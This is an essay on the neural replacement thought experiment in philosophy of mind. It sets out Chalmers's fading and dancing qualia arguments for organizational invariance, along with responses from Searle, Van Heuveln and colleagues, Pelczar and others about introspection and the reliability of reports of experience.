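# Introspection and gradual change: fading qualia and neural replacement

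## The thought experiment and the question it raises

Neural replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces one neuron in a conscious person's brain with an artificial part that does the same job, then replaces another, and another, until no neurons remain. If the parts work as described, the person talks and acts as before throughout, still describing bright colors and bad headaches. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, the person feels at the end, and about what happens to the feeling along the way.

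The scenario bears on whether experience depends on the material of the brain or on the way its parts work together. It also bears on self-knowledge, because if experience could fade while a person's descriptions of it stayed the same, then people can be badly wrong about what they are feeling now, and a sincere description of experience is weaker evidence than it seems.

### From one neuron to all of them

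The philosopher David Chalmers gave the scenario its best-known form in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). A neuron receives signals from other cells, mostly chemical ones, and under the right conditions sends out a pulse that affects the cells after it. Chalmers replaces the neuron with a silicon chip that has tiny converters on either side. The receiving converters turn the electrical signals and chemical ions that would have reached the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes the neuron's response, and the converters on the far side turn it into electrical and chemical output, so the neighboring cells receive exactly what the neuron would have sent them.

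Next, a chip replaces the neighboring neuron. The two chips don't need converters between them, so an ordinary digital connection links them instead. As the patch of silicon grows, it exchanges chemical signals only at its edge. In the last case, chips have replaced every neuron, along with the glial cells (the brain's other main cell type) if those turn out to matter. The body remains, with converters linking the chips to the senses and muscles. The argument needs only this series of cases, each slightly different from the one before, so it doesn't matter that replacing the brain's roughly hundred billion neurons at one per second would take more than three thousand years.

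That row is the replacement series. Chalmers calls its last member Robot and a system about halfway along Joe. On the view he opposes, Joe's experience has faded but not yet disappeared.

### Experience, judgment and organization

Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like for a subject to see, hear or feel something. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the qualities of experience, such as the redness of red as someone sees it or the throb of a headache. Introspection is whatever process leads a subject to judgments about its own current experience. These judgments are inner, while a report is an outward statement such as "I see bright red". Either can occur without the other, as when a liar reports a pain without judging that there is one, or a paralyzed patient judges that there is a pain but cannot report it.

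Chalmers uses "functional organization" to mean the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. A specification of this organization lists the parts, the possible states of each, the rules by which each part's next state depends on the inputs and the parts' current states, and the rules that determine the outputs. It does not include what the parts are made of.

A toy system with three parts, A, B and C, makes this concrete. Each part can be on or off. The input is a button and the output is a bell. Part A is on at a given step if someone was pressing the button at the step before. B is on if A was on at the step before. C is on if A and B were both on at the step before, and the bell rings whenever C is on. Here is what happens when someone presses the button for two steps and then lets go:

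| Step | Button | A | B | C | Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressed | off | off | off | silent |
| 2 | pressed | on | off | off | silent |
| 3 | released | on | on | off | silent |
| 4 | released | off | on | on | rings |
| 5 | released | off | off | off | silent |

An engineer could build this from three electrical relays, with "on" meaning current flows, or from three water tanks, with "on" meaning the tank is full. Both machines would run through the same five rows. The engineer could also replace relay B with a tank, adding a pump that fills it when A carries current and a float switch that sends current on to C. The pump and float switch play the same role as the converters around Chalmers's chip. A clockwork timer that rang the bell after a two-step press would behave like these machines from the outside, but it would have a different organization because none of its parts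 correspond to A, B and C.

A functional duplicate of a person is a system that has the same functional organization, described finely enough to determine all of the person's behavior, and is in corresponding states at the time. The description must be fine because a brain has organization at many levels, and a coarse description, such as one that treats the two hemispheres as a two-part system, would fit many brains that behave differently. Chalmers thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough. The states must correspond because a sleeping twin could have the same wiring but plainly not the same experiences. In the toy case, the twins would be two identical machines on different rows of the table.

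### Why the whole series talks alike

Chalmers imagines the original person at a basketball game, with a headache, surrounded by shouting and watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. The person remarks on how vivid the red is. Movements of the mouth and throat produce those words, and the firing of certain neurons causes those movements, which depends on the firing of other neurons. If a chip replaces one neuron and gives the same output for every input, each cell downstream receives the same input as before and responds in the same way, so the person makes the same remark. The same reasoning applies to the next replacement, starting from the brain that already has one chip, and to each replacement after that.

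Robot therefore praises the red uniforms too. If someone asks Joe whether the colors have gone a little dull lately, Joe answers as the original person would have. This follows from the definition of a functional duplicate, so no experiment is needed to show it, and it applies to hesitations and puzzled frowns as well as words.

For judgments, the conclusion needs the further premise that a judgment is just a state with the right causes and effects. If that is true, Joe shares the original person's judgments as well as the reports, and so judges that the red is vivid. If judging that one sees red takes something more, perhaps the experience itself, then two systems could say the same sentence without making the same judgment. Much of the later dispute depends on this premise.

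### Sudden loss or gradual fading

Suppose someone holds that Robot feels nothing because silicon is the wrong material for experience. This supposed lack of all experience in a functional duplicate is called absent qualia. The original person does have experience, so on this view experience disappears somewhere in the series between the person and Robot. Chalmers sees two ways this could happen. Either a single replacement removes rich experience all at once, or experience weakens over many replacements, so that some members of the series have less of it than the original person but more than none.

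Sudden loss would have odd consequences. Replacing one particular neuron with a chip would have to eliminate, say, someone's entire visual experience, and an experimenter could turn that experience on and off by switching between the neuron and the chip. It is hard to see why this should happen at 50 percent silicon rather than 25. If the experimenter replaced that neuron piece by piece, the loss would depend on a few molecules.

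One might object that small causes often have large effects, as in the weather. Chalmers replies that in such systems the effect still varies continuously with the cause, so even a steep change passes through intermediate values, which is what fading means. This is a good reply, and the brain's size strengthens it. Even if the entire loss occurred between 49.9 and 50.1 percent silicon, it would be spread over some two hundred million replacements. Still, Chalmers grants that he cannot disprove sudden loss, and the case against it rests on a comparison with the laws of physics known so far. Someone who thinks experience is all or nothing can accept the discontinuity, including the implication that replacing a single neuron would end experience.

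Most of the argument has therefore concerned the other option, fading qualia, in which experience would gradually weaken along the series while function stays the same. In Chalmers's example, Joe sees tepid pink where the original person sees bright red, and shades that the original person can tell apart in experience look alike to Joe. He experiences the shouting in the arena as a distant rumble and his headache as a mild twinge. When people fall asleep, their speech and attention fail as their experience fades, but Joe is as alert as anyone in the arena and complains about the noise. Chalmers thinks that no rational being could be so wrong about its own experience, and concludes that experience doesn't fade and that Robot has it in full.

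### Two kinds of possibility

The question about Robot is whether the actual laws of nature permit a silicon duplicate with no inner life. This is a question about natural possibility, which is narrower than logical possibility. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. Many people can imagine such a duplicate and some can't, but that bears at most on whether it is logically possible. Chalmers points out that a world without relativity is intelligible, and that this is no evidence against Einstein's theory.

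The principle he defends, organizational invariance, is the claim that functional duplicates of a conscious system have the same experiences as that system. It concerns only natural possibility. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this leaves two possibilities open. Under different laws of nature, duplicates made of different materials might have different experiences, or some might have none. And the actual laws might restrict the suitable materials so tightly that only neurons, glia and the like could have the organization that consciousness requires. Organizational invariance would then be true, but there would be no silicon Robot for it to apply to.

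The distinction also separates Robot from a zombie. A zombie, in the strict sense, is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. Philosophers use zombies to argue that experience is something over and above the physical, and for that purpose logical possibility is what they need. Robot is full of silicon, and so it is not physically identical to anyone with a normal brain. Someone can therefore hold that the laws of nature rule out zombies, because the same matter in the same arrangement always produces the same experience, and hold in the next breath that Robot feels nothing. That combination is consistent, and the replacement series puts pressure on it in a way that arguments about zombies do not. (Usage varies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* the word covers creatures that look and behave like normal humans and have no subjective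 consciousness, with no requirement of physical identity.)

### Where the scenario came from

The scenario grew out of a dispute over functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, not the material that plays it. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the pattern in which neurons fire in a brain that is in pain. It seemed doubtful that the population as a whole would be in pain. Two years later John Searle argued that running a computer program could never by itself produce understanding, and that a machine would also need the causal powers of a brain. Examples like these tend to end in a stand-off. Chalmers finds it no less strange that a hundred billion neurons do give rise to consciousness.

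A gradual series of replacements shifts the dispute from the outlandish system at the end to the cases in the middle, where the subject still has most of a human brain. Pylyshyn made this move in *The ‘causal power’ of machines* (1980), a short commentary on Searle's article. If chips replaced more and more of your brain cells, he wrote, then on Searle's view you would go on speaking just as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it." Pylyshyn found this astonishing and meant it as an objection to Searle's view of meaning, not experience. Searle replied that he had offered no proof that silicon could not stand in for the brain's electrochemistry, and that the question was empirical.

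Steven Savitt returned to the subject in the same journal in 1982. In *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda (1985) used the scenario to argue against physicalists who reject functionalism. In his version, tiny people with devices for reading and writing signals replace the neurons of a man named Fred one at a time. The roboticist Hans Moravec took up the scenario in a 1988 book. According to *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2018), Moravec thought that equivalent electronic neurons would leave conscious experience unchanged.

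Searle took up the case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), describing a patient who feels experience shrinking away while the patient's own voice calmly reports that all is well. Özkural reads Searle as predicting that experience would vanish. Chalmers reads him as offering this as one of several possibilities, including one in which the patient slowly becomes paralyzed. Chalmers's 1995 paper followed, and then his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996), which argues for organizational invariance from fading qualia and a companion case, dancing qualia, in which experience supposedly switches back and forth unnoticed when someone swaps one circuit for a functionally identical one.

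### What to ask about the person in the middle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the thought experiment in which a disease destroys the neurons of a man named Otto one after another. Surgeons replace them with artificial ones. Searle operates these by radio from a room, without knowing what they are for. By hypothesis, the rest of the world will not notice any difference, but the question is whether Otto will.

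That question contains at least two. One is whether Otto could be sincerely mistaken, judging his experience to be vivid when it is dim. The other is whether he could notice the change, or protest if he did. Searle's patient notices everything and makes no mistake, but cannot say so. A man might also fail in the opposite way, judging correctly each day how red things look to him but never noticing that they looked redder ten years ago.

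The people around Otto face a separate question about what his reports show them. Answering the other questions doesn't settle this one. Suppose that Robot's experience is as rich as anyone's and that Robot is right about all of it. A listener might still doubt that Robot's reports are any evidence of this, if a system with that organization would have said the same thing whether or not it felt anything.

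## The view that a rational person could not be so wrong

Chalmers thinks that Otto could not sincerely judge his experience to be vivid once it had grown dim. He bases this on a general claim that conscious beings who are thinking clearly know roughly what they are experiencing. He does not rely on Otto's assurances, since everyone in the replacement series gives the same ones. If the general claim is true of Joe, who is halfway along the series, then Joe's experience has not faded.

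### The fading argument step by step

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for a philosophy course, gives the argument in two premises about natural possibility: if absent qualia are possible then fading qualia are possible, and fading qualia are not possible. It follows that absent qualia are not possible either. Most of the dispute is about the grounds for ruling out fading, so a longer version is more useful:

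1. Suppose that the laws of nature allow a functional duplicate of a conscious person to have no experience, and that Robot is one.
2. Then experience disappears somewhere between the person and Robot, either all at once or by fading over many replacements.
3. The laws of nature do not allow it to disappear all at once.
4. So it fades, and in the middle of the series there is Joe, who is conscious but whose experience is much weaker than the original person's.
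5. Joe is rational and has no malfunction, because he works exactly as the original person does.
6. Joe judges his experience to be as vivid and detailed as the original person judges theirs to be, and so he is wrong about nearly all of it.
7. **The introspection premise:** a conscious, rational being with no malfunction can generally judge its own experience correctly.
8. If the introspection premise is true, there can be no such being as Joe, and the supposition about Robot is false.

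Chalmers says "generally" because he accepts that people misjudge their experience when they are distracted or irrational. His premise rules out wholesale error in someone who is attentive and clear-headed. Robot would not violate it even if Robot felt nothing, because there would in a sense be nobody there to be wrong. The argument therefore depends on Joe, who does feel something.

### Joe at the basketball game

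Here is how things stand with Joe, on the supposition that his experience has faded:

| | Original person's experience | Joe's experience | What both say and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniforms | bright red and yellow | tepid pink and murky brown | the colors are vivid |
| Two similar reds | two shades | one shade | the reds look different |
| Crowd | loud shouting | a distant rumble | it is very noisy |
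| Headache | throbbing | a mild twinge | it hurts badly |

The two similar reds are the strangest case. Joe's visual system still separates wavelengths of light as finely as the original person's does. If someone hands him two shirts in these reds, he can pick out the darker one every time, and he judges that they look different. But he is wrong about how they look, because they look the same to him. The ability that lets him tell the shirts apart contributes nothing to his experience of them.

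Chalmers says in a reply to one critic, William Greenberg, that the particular colors don't matter. The argument needs only that experience loses strength and detail before it disappears. If every shade stayed distinct until the last moment and then all vanished together, that would be another case of sudden loss.

Step 6 assumes that a judgment is just a state with the right causes and effects, but Chalmers does not think that beliefs about experience are entirely like this. In replies to critics that he kept up until about 2005, he says that a zombie would not have the same beliefs as a conscious person, because experience helps make up the content of those beliefs. Someone could apply this to Joe and say that the tepid pink might be part of his thought "this is vivid red" and change its content, making the thought true. I doubt that this would remove much of his error, because he also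 judges that he is experiencing many different reds when he is experiencing few, and it is hard to see how a paler experience could change the meaning of "many".

### Why believe the introspection premise

Chalmers argues from familiar cases that conscious beings with the right concepts can form reasonable judgments about their experience, and that when they go badly wrong, something has damaged their thinking. He counts blindness denial, in which blind people insist that they can see, as an example of such damage. Joe, by contrast, is sensible in conversation and draws the same inferences as anyone else.

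However, the familiar cases all involve brains made of neurons, and Joe's is half silicon, so the premise may not extend to him. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argues that it does by proposing a law of nature. He uses "awareness" for the state in which information is directly available to control behavior, including speech. In his own case, experience and awareness correspond in such detail that he thinks chance cannot explain it. He concludes that experience accompanies awareness in any system, and that their structures match. In Joe they would not match, because his awareness distinguishes shades of red that his experience does not.

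The evidence would also fit a law that awareness brings experience only under some extra condition, which Chalmers calls the X-factor. The condition could be being Australian, being within a hundred million miles of a star, or being David Chalmers, since he has met all three. Nobody takes such laws seriously, because the extra condition complicates the law and explains nothing, and he thinks that requiring neurons is no better.

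That last comparison is too quick, because nationality plays no part in how a brain works, while every case of experience that anyone has good evidence of depends on neurons. It is not silly to suspect that their chemistry matters. Chalmers can answer that the chemistry explains what people say and judge about their experience only through the functions it carries out, and that a chip could carry out the same functions. I think this makes his law the simpler hypothesis, but it can easily be wrong because the subject is poorly understood.

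The long list of familiar cases is also weaker support than it looks. As Chalmers points out, researchers have no "experience meter", so they learn what other people experience mainly from what those people say and do. If researchers start by trusting the reports of sober, attentive people, they will seldom find such people badly wrong about their experience, even if such errors are common. Each person can also consult their own case, but only by introspecting, and the reliability of introspection is what is in question. Ned Block makes a different objection, denying that Joe is free of malfunction.

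### Falling asleep, wind-up brains and heaps

Chalmers argues that falling asleep is not a counterexample to the introspection premise, because function fades along with experience. A drowsy person does not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences unless they have begun to dream, in which case they probably are having intense experiences. He gives the same reply about the evolutionary line from people back to trilobites, along which experience presumably gets poorer. For example, a dog has a poorer experience of color than a human and is also worse at telling colors apart.

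The same reply helps with a harder case from the critic Mark Bishop. The toy machine described earlier rang a bell when someone pressed a button for two steps. An engineer could gradually remove every connection that the machine will not need on one particular occasion, until it runs through its five rows whether or not anyone touches the button. A brain altered in the same way would end up going through one fixed sequence of states. If experience could not fade along the way, that brain would be conscious, which is hard to believe. Chalmers answers that the process would gradually destroy the brain's beliefs and other cognitive states, because these depend on how the brain would have responded to different inputs. Experience could then fade along with them, as it does in sleep. The reply works, but it commits him to the view, which he accepts, that experience depends partly on what a system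 would have done in circumstances that never arise.

Another complaint is that the fading argument is a sorites. In the standard example of a sorites, a million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain is a heap. In a sorites about the replacement series, the premises would be that the original person is conscious and that replacing one neuron never ends consciousness, and the conclusion would be that Robot is conscious.

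Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites. He allows that there might be a continuum from rich experience to none, just as there are borderline heaps, but objects to the intermediate cases because the beings in them would be wildly mistaken. Mogensen adds that by allowing experience to fade to nothing, Chalmers seems to allow that replacing one neuron could take a system from very faint experience to none. A sorites argument would need the premise that this can't happen. So the charge fails, but "conscious" may still be a vague word, and some replies to Chalmers's argument depend on its being vague.

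### How much the argument claims

Chalmers offers a plausibility argument, not a proof, and he notes that nobody can disprove even the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. He claims only that the laws of nature probably do not allow Joe. He compares the scenario to Schrödinger's cat, which did not settle how to interpret quantum mechanics but raised a difficulty for every interpretation. Opponents can still accept Joe, or a sudden loss of consciousness, if they are willing to defend a position that seems implausible.

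How hard it is to accept that Joe could be so wrong depends on what a person already believes about introspection. For someone who thinks that healthy people are often badly wrong about their own experience, Joe is only a more extreme case of something common. The argument is most persuasive to people who start out trusting introspection.

The argument also does not show that experience is nothing more than functional organization. Chalmers thinks this organization guarantees experience under the actual laws of nature, but he leaves open whether the two are the same thing. He calls this view nonreductive functionalism.

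### The dancing argument

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has some experience. Robot might still see blue where the original person sees red, a supposed difference that philosophers call inverted qualia. The fading argument can't exclude this, because the systems in the middle might see purple, say, and they would be right when they claimed to have intense experiences with many distinctions in them.

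Chalmers therefore gives a different argument. He supposes that the person sees red and that Robot, the person's functional duplicate, sees blue. He divides the series from all neurons to all silicon into ten steps of 10 percent each. At least one step must change experience enough that one person who had both the earlier and the later experience could tell them apart.

For example, suppose that red and blue are fifty units apart, where one unit is the smallest difference in color that a person can notice. If the change from red to blue takes ten steps, at least one step must cover five or more units. The total distance is greater if the route passes through other colors on the way.

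So two neighbors in the series differ in at most a tenth of their makeup but have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, Chalmers takes one to be the original person, who sees red, and calls the other Bill. He supposes that Bill sees blue, though a smaller difference would be enough. Bill has a silicon circuit where the person has a neural one, and they are otherwise alike.

Now a surgeon installs a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in the person's head as a backup. Both circuits receive the same inputs, so their states stay synchronized, but a switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain. While the neural circuit is in control, the backup has no influence on the person's thinking, and the person sees red when looking at an apple.

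When someone flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over and the neural one is left idle. Apart from that idle circuit, the person is now just like Bill, and so should see blue. Flipping the switch again brings back red, and repeated flips make the person's experience alternate between the two colors.

But the person notices nothing. Both circuits do the same job, so the rest of the brain carries on as if nobody had touched the switch. The person doesn't flinch, hesitate or think "that was odd". *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, which restates the argument, makes explicit the assumption that noticing is one of the cognitive processes on which behavior depends. If switching circuits doesn't change those processes, it doesn't change what the person notices either.

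Chalmers finds this case even harder to accept than Joe's. He relies on the principle that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a significant change in their experience. Joe is wrong about an experience that stays the same from one moment to the next, whereas the person with the switch misses a sudden and striking change while attending to it. The argument also applies to absent qualia. If the Robot felt nothing, then somewhere in the series leading to it, two neighboring systems would have experiences that differed noticeably in strength. Switching between their circuits would make the colors go from vivid to tepid and back.

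The principle has limits. In change blindness, people miss large changes in a scene when they are attending to something else, but *What Panpsychists Should Reject* points out that they could notice those changes if they attended to the right feature. Mogensen mentions the hypothesis that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. Nobody would notice such gaps, because nobody would be conscious during them. But the person with the switch is conscious throughout and can attend to the apple as closely as they like.

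In a reply to the philosopher John Hawthorne, Chalmers compares the switch case to one in which someone has arranged a man's mind so that he sometimes thinks 5 + 7 = 12 and sometimes 14, without being able to tell the difference. He says the dancing scenario "involves highly unusual cognitive functioning." The exchange is about a priori knowledge, but the remark is hard to reconcile with his claim that the person with the switch is in perfect working order. If failing to tell red from blue counts as a cognitive defect, a principle about people without defects does not apply to that person.

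### If it can happen, it may be happening now

Chalmers warns that if experience could dance unnoticed, colors may be dancing before everyone's eyes now. The molecules in a brain are always moving and changing. Evolution would tend to keep the brain's functions stable, because survival depends on them. But if experience depends on properties that make no difference to function, evolution would not tend to keep it stable.

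One possible reply is that experience depends on being made of living neurons, not on the exact arrangement of molecules. A neuron with a few new molecules is still a neuron, but a chip isn't. Chalmers says that function provides the only principled place to draw a line, but he gives no detailed argument against drawing it at living cells, and many biologists might find that the natural place.

His other point is harder to avoid. People ordinarily dismiss the idea that their colors are dancing by saying they would have noticed. Anyone who thinks the person with the switch would not notice can't give that answer. They can still say that normal brains are stable in whatever way matters, but they can't support this by pointing out that their experience seems stable, since it would seem stable either way.

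The warning is about what it is reasonable to believe, not about certainty. The philosopher Noa Latham argued that people can be certain that their experience has not changed radically in the very recent past, and that dancing qualia must therefore be logically impossible. Chalmers disagrees. He thinks people cannot be certain that no such change occurred, just as they cannot be certain that the world did not come into existence a moment ago, but that they have good reason to reject both possibilities.

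Chalmers adds that someone could in principle install the switch in him and ask what he sees. He knows he would say that the apple stayed red and nothing odd happened. He thinks this would leave him more convinced, and that others would find the evidence hard to dispute. But by his own argument he would say the same thing if the colors were dancing, so his report would be no evidence either way. His case is better without this test, and has to rest entirely on the implausibility of missing such a change.

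### One subject or two

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, accept that it would be very implausible for one person to fail to notice the dance, but they object that the argument never shows that there is only one person. With the neural circuit connected, the whole system is what they call CarboBob, and with the silicon circuit connected, it is SiliBob. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, so the experience changes when someone flips the switch. It doesn't follow that either of them experiences a change, just as neither of us has failed to notice anything if I see red and you then see blue.

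Chalmers replies that this is why he replaces so little. Replacing half a brain might produce a new person, but replacing a small part of the visual cortex surely would not, and he is willing to use 5 percent if 10 seems too much. Greenberg raised the same objection, and Chalmers gave him a similar answer. He grants that it isn't enough for Bob to feel like the same person and say that he is, since that would also be true after a 75 percent replacement. Bob must really be the same person, which a small replacement makes plausible.

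I think Chalmers has the stronger argument here. People survive strokes that destroy more than a small patch of cortex, and nobody supposes that a different person wakes up afterward. Van Heuveln and colleagues try to avoid the question of identity by asking only whether the newly connected system experiences a change, and they argue that it does not. But Chalmers agrees that it does not, and this is the result he finds absurd. It stops being absurd only if SiliBob is someone new, so their reply still depends on the question of identity.

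They also imagine replacing Bob's whole brain in an instant, destroying the old one each time. SiliBob would obviously not notice that CarboBob had seen red, since SiliBob might have come into existence with no CarboBob before him. This seems right, but identity is most in doubt when the whole brain is replaced, so we can learn little from this case about a replacement that leaves at least nine-tenths of the brain in place.

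Van Heuveln and colleagues make a more damaging point about memory. To notice a change, Bob has to compare what he sees now with what he saw a moment ago. They suggest that remembering how something looked involves some of the same mechanisms as seeing it. If so, the silicon circuit produces Bob's memory of the apple as well as his present experience of it. He sees blue and remembers blue, so the apple seems never to have changed. Even if Bob is one person throughout, this explains how he could miss the dance without strangely failing to recognize what he is experiencing now. His mistake is about the past, and people often make mistakes of that kind. Chalmers could reply that an attentive person should not be wrong about how an apple looked one second ago. That is reasonable, but less compelling than the claim that he should not be wrong about how it looks now.

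Michael Pelczar objected in 2008 that arguments of this kind support only the weaker conclusion that a person with the same functional organization at two times has the same kind of experience at both. That leaves open whether two people with the same organization have the same experiences. To extend the conclusion from one person to two, the dancing argument relies on the assumption that the person with the switch, once physically like Bill, must see what Bill sees. Someone could deny this assumption by holding that experience depends partly on who the subject is, or on the subject's past.

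Chalmers sees part of this gap himself. He considers the idea that someone born in the Southern Hemisphere might see green where a physical twin born in the North sees red. The dancing argument can't exclude this, because flipping a switch doesn't change where a person was born. But the place of birth would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain, and we have no reason to believe it does. The logical gap that Pelczar identified is real, but I don't think it helps people who think silicon is the wrong material very much. They object to the chips, but to use the gap they would have to say that the person's identity or history makes the difference. Pelczar himself argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that a system can have a conscious mind if its inputs and outputs are organized like those of a human brain, whatever structure supports them.

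Chalmers also lists some smaller gaps. The argument does not exclude differences too slight to notice, such as the difference between two dark reds, which ten unnoticeable steps could cover. He suggests that the argument would apply even to a slightly larger difference if color experience depends on one small area, because the surgeon could then replace the whole area in a single step. The argument also does not exclude changes at the edge of vision, which the person isn't attending to. Nor does it cover a duplicate that runs much faster or slower than a human brain, because the two could not exchange parts. He finds it arbitrary that experience should depend on material only in these cases, and that seems fair.

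### Chalmers's change of mind

In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing argument was the stronger of the two. Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since reversed this ranking, citing a note on page 24 of Chalmers's *The Character of Consciousness* (2010), but Mogensen gives no reason for the change.

The objections above would supply one, though it may not have been his. The dancing argument needs the same person to exist before and after the switch, with a memory good enough for a comparison, whereas the fading argument needs neither because Joe can be wrong about his headache at a single moment.

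The new ranking has a drawback, because only the dancing argument deals with inverted qualia. Someone who accepts the fading argument and rejects the dancing one should conclude that Robot's experiences are as rich as the original person's, but has no argument here that they are the same. The uniforms that look red to the person might look blue to Robot. The fading argument alone therefore does not establish organizational invariance, which implies that the uniforms look the same to both.

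## The view that the person would protest and not be heard

Joe is implausible because he is so wrong about his own experience. Searle's patient also loses his experience as the chips go in, but he knows it and can't say so. If this could happen to a functional duplicate, experience could fade without the person misjudging it, and the fading qualia argument would fail.

### Three outcomes of one operation

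In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle imagines a patient who is slowly going blind because his brain is deteriorating. Doctors put silicon chips into his visual cortex, and his sight returns. The deterioration spreads, and the doctors keep adding chips until they have replaced his whole brain. Searle describes three ways this could turn out.

In one scenario, the patient's thoughts, experiences and memories continue unchanged, because the chips can produce them as well as his behavior. Searle thinks it absurd to expect this of real silicon, but he calls that an empirical opinion and says that reasoning alone cannot rule out the possibility.

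In another, the patient's experience gradually shrinks to nothing while his behavior stays normal, so nobody else notices. As it shrinks, the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

In the remaining outcome, the patient thinks and feels as before but can move less and less, until he is completely paralyzed. He hears the doctors decide that he is brain dead and might as well be unplugged, but he cannot object.

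Only the case in which the patient goes blind threatens Chalmers's argument. The patient judges correctly that he can't see, and only his report is false, whereas Joe's judgment and report are both false. Oddly, though, Searle's patient is losing his sight while he still hears well enough to follow the doctors and thinks clearly enough to work out what has happened to him. His protest must therefore come partway through the operation, because by the end his conscious thought has gone too.

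### Why watching the patient doesn't help

Doctors who only watch and listen can't tell the patient whose mind has survived from the patient who is going blind, since both say the same things. Nor can they tell the paralyzed patient from someone who has lost consciousness. Searle concludes that consciousness and behavior could each exist without the other. He asks readers to imagine each case from the patient's point of view, where the differences are obvious.

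He thinks we can know about other minds. He is sure that his dog is conscious, partly because of how it behaves and partly because its eyes, ears and skin work in much the same way as his own. If scientists found out exactly what in the brain causes consciousness, they could look for it in other animals. So an observer who knew enough about the patient's brain might be better able to tell whether he was conscious than one who only listened to him.

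Searle also makes a stronger claim, that functional role is as irrelevant to the existence of consciousness as behavior is. His three cases don't support it. He supposes that the brain regions responsible for consciousness decay while the chips reproduce the input-output functions of the central nervous system as a whole, which is how he explains experience vanishing while behavior continues. Chalmers requires much more, because each of his chips has to do the job of a single neuron. Chips that only have to get the overall output right could work differently inside, like the clockwork timer that rings the bell on time without any of the toy machine's parts.

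If the chips have that much freedom, it is easy to construct a case like Searle's. Suppose the surgeon installs a separate silicon system that takes signals from the eyes and ears and controls the mouth, and leaves the living tissue connected only to the ears. That tissue might well support someone who hears the doctors, sees nothing and can't speak, while the silicon system does the talking. An electrode in the living tissue could detect the difference, because those cells would no longer be firing as they did when the patient could see. This case doesn't conflict with organizational invariance, because the organization has changed.

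### No room for a new thought

Chalmers treats Searle's patient as one of the cases in the replacement series and replies that the system could not form the new thoughts. The patient supposedly now believes that he can't see, wants to cry out, and is amazed at his own voice. Unless the mind is independent of the body, these states must change some process in the system, even if the change never affects behavior.

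But no process is available to produce the new thoughts. The surviving neurons helped support the patient's ordinary thoughts, and they still work as they did before. The chips do what the missing neurons would have done, and Searle is very unlikely to say that the chips are thinking the new thoughts. The only other possibility is that combining neurons with silicon produces these thoughts without changing how either works.

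Chalmers grants that it might seem just plausible that a change of material could turn a few experiences from red to blue. He thinks going from enjoying a basketball game to thinking "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" is a much bigger change. Under the law connecting brains with thoughts, the same pattern of activity would have to produce delight at the colors when it occurs in neurons, and dismay when some of it occurs in silicon.

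The dispute resumed when Searle reviewed Chalmers's book in *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997). In the exchange that followed, Searle said Chalmers simply assumes that a person who consciously notices a change will behave accordingly. Chalmers answered that he had argued for this at length and that Searle had never addressed the problem of the arbitrary law.

Searle also pointed to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that in severe cases can paralyze people while leaving them fully conscious. He argued that these patients have the same functional organization as unconscious people, since they behave the same way. Chalmers replied that much goes on in their heads that doesn't go on in an unconscious person's. He is clearly right, and philosophers moved from behaviorism to functionalism partly to deal with cases like paralysis. For the same reason, Chalmers sets aside the outcome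 in which the chips leave the patient paralyzed. Such chips have not preserved the patient's functional organization, so the case isn't evidence about functional duplicates.

### What a thought would have to be

The no-room reply depends on the assumption that thoughts can't change unless some process in the system changes. Functionalists about thought will accept this, but Searle is not one of them. What would a thought have to be for the patient's thoughts to change while every part of his brain kept doing the same job?

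The realization by Searle's patient that something is wrong could be a state of a nonphysical mind. That mind would have to do its own reasoning, understanding the doctors, remembering what seeing was like and realizing that something was wrong, all without any matching activity in the brain. This requires more than the belief that experience is nonphysical, which Chalmers himself holds.

Such a mind would normally have to influence the brain, or it would be hard to explain why people's words match their thoughts. But if the mind influences neurons, a chip that does everything a neuron does must also respond to the mind, so the patient can scream. To keep him quiet, the chips would have to ignore his mind and produce the signals that neurons would have produced if he had been calm. Dualism allows for such chips but gives no reason to expect them, and they would not do everything that neurons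 do.

Another possibility is that thoughts get their content from experience. Searle leans this way, because he holds that we understand unconscious mental states only in terms derived from conscious ones. The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that a person's conscious experience determines much of what they think, so two beings with exactly the same stream of experience would share many thoughts even in very different surroundings. On their view, thinking itself has a felt character. For example, "the chicken is ready to eat" seems different depending on whether the listener takes it to be about a hungry bird or about dinner.

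On this view, thoughts can change while function stays the same. If experience depends on neurons and thought depends on experience, then replacing neurons could change what the patient thinks, even if he has no soul. Chalmers can't reject the idea entirely, because he accepts that experience helps make up the content of beliefs about experience.

However, it doesn't give Searle the change he needs. If silicon is a poor material for experience, adding chips should take experience away, but Searle's patient also gains new experiences. He is amazed by his own voice and has an urge to scream, neither of which was true before the operation.

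The new experiences also have to make sense together. When the doctor asks about the red object, the patient thinks that he can't see it, and he is appalled to hear his own voice say that he can. Each thought is a reasonable response to what came before, but his brain is going through the steps that normally lead a person to see something red and say so. If he is still horrified the next morning, he must remember the day before, yet his brain contains no record of any horror. A lack of suitable material might explain why some experience is missing, but not why a new and coherent train of thought has appeared with nothing in the brain's activity to match it.

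Chalmers's reply therefore works against the silent protest, at least for anyone who isn't a very strong dualist. It doesn't show that the patient's experience survives, because someone who thinks that thought depends on experience can still say that the patient's thoughts fade along with his sight.

### Words that lose their meaning

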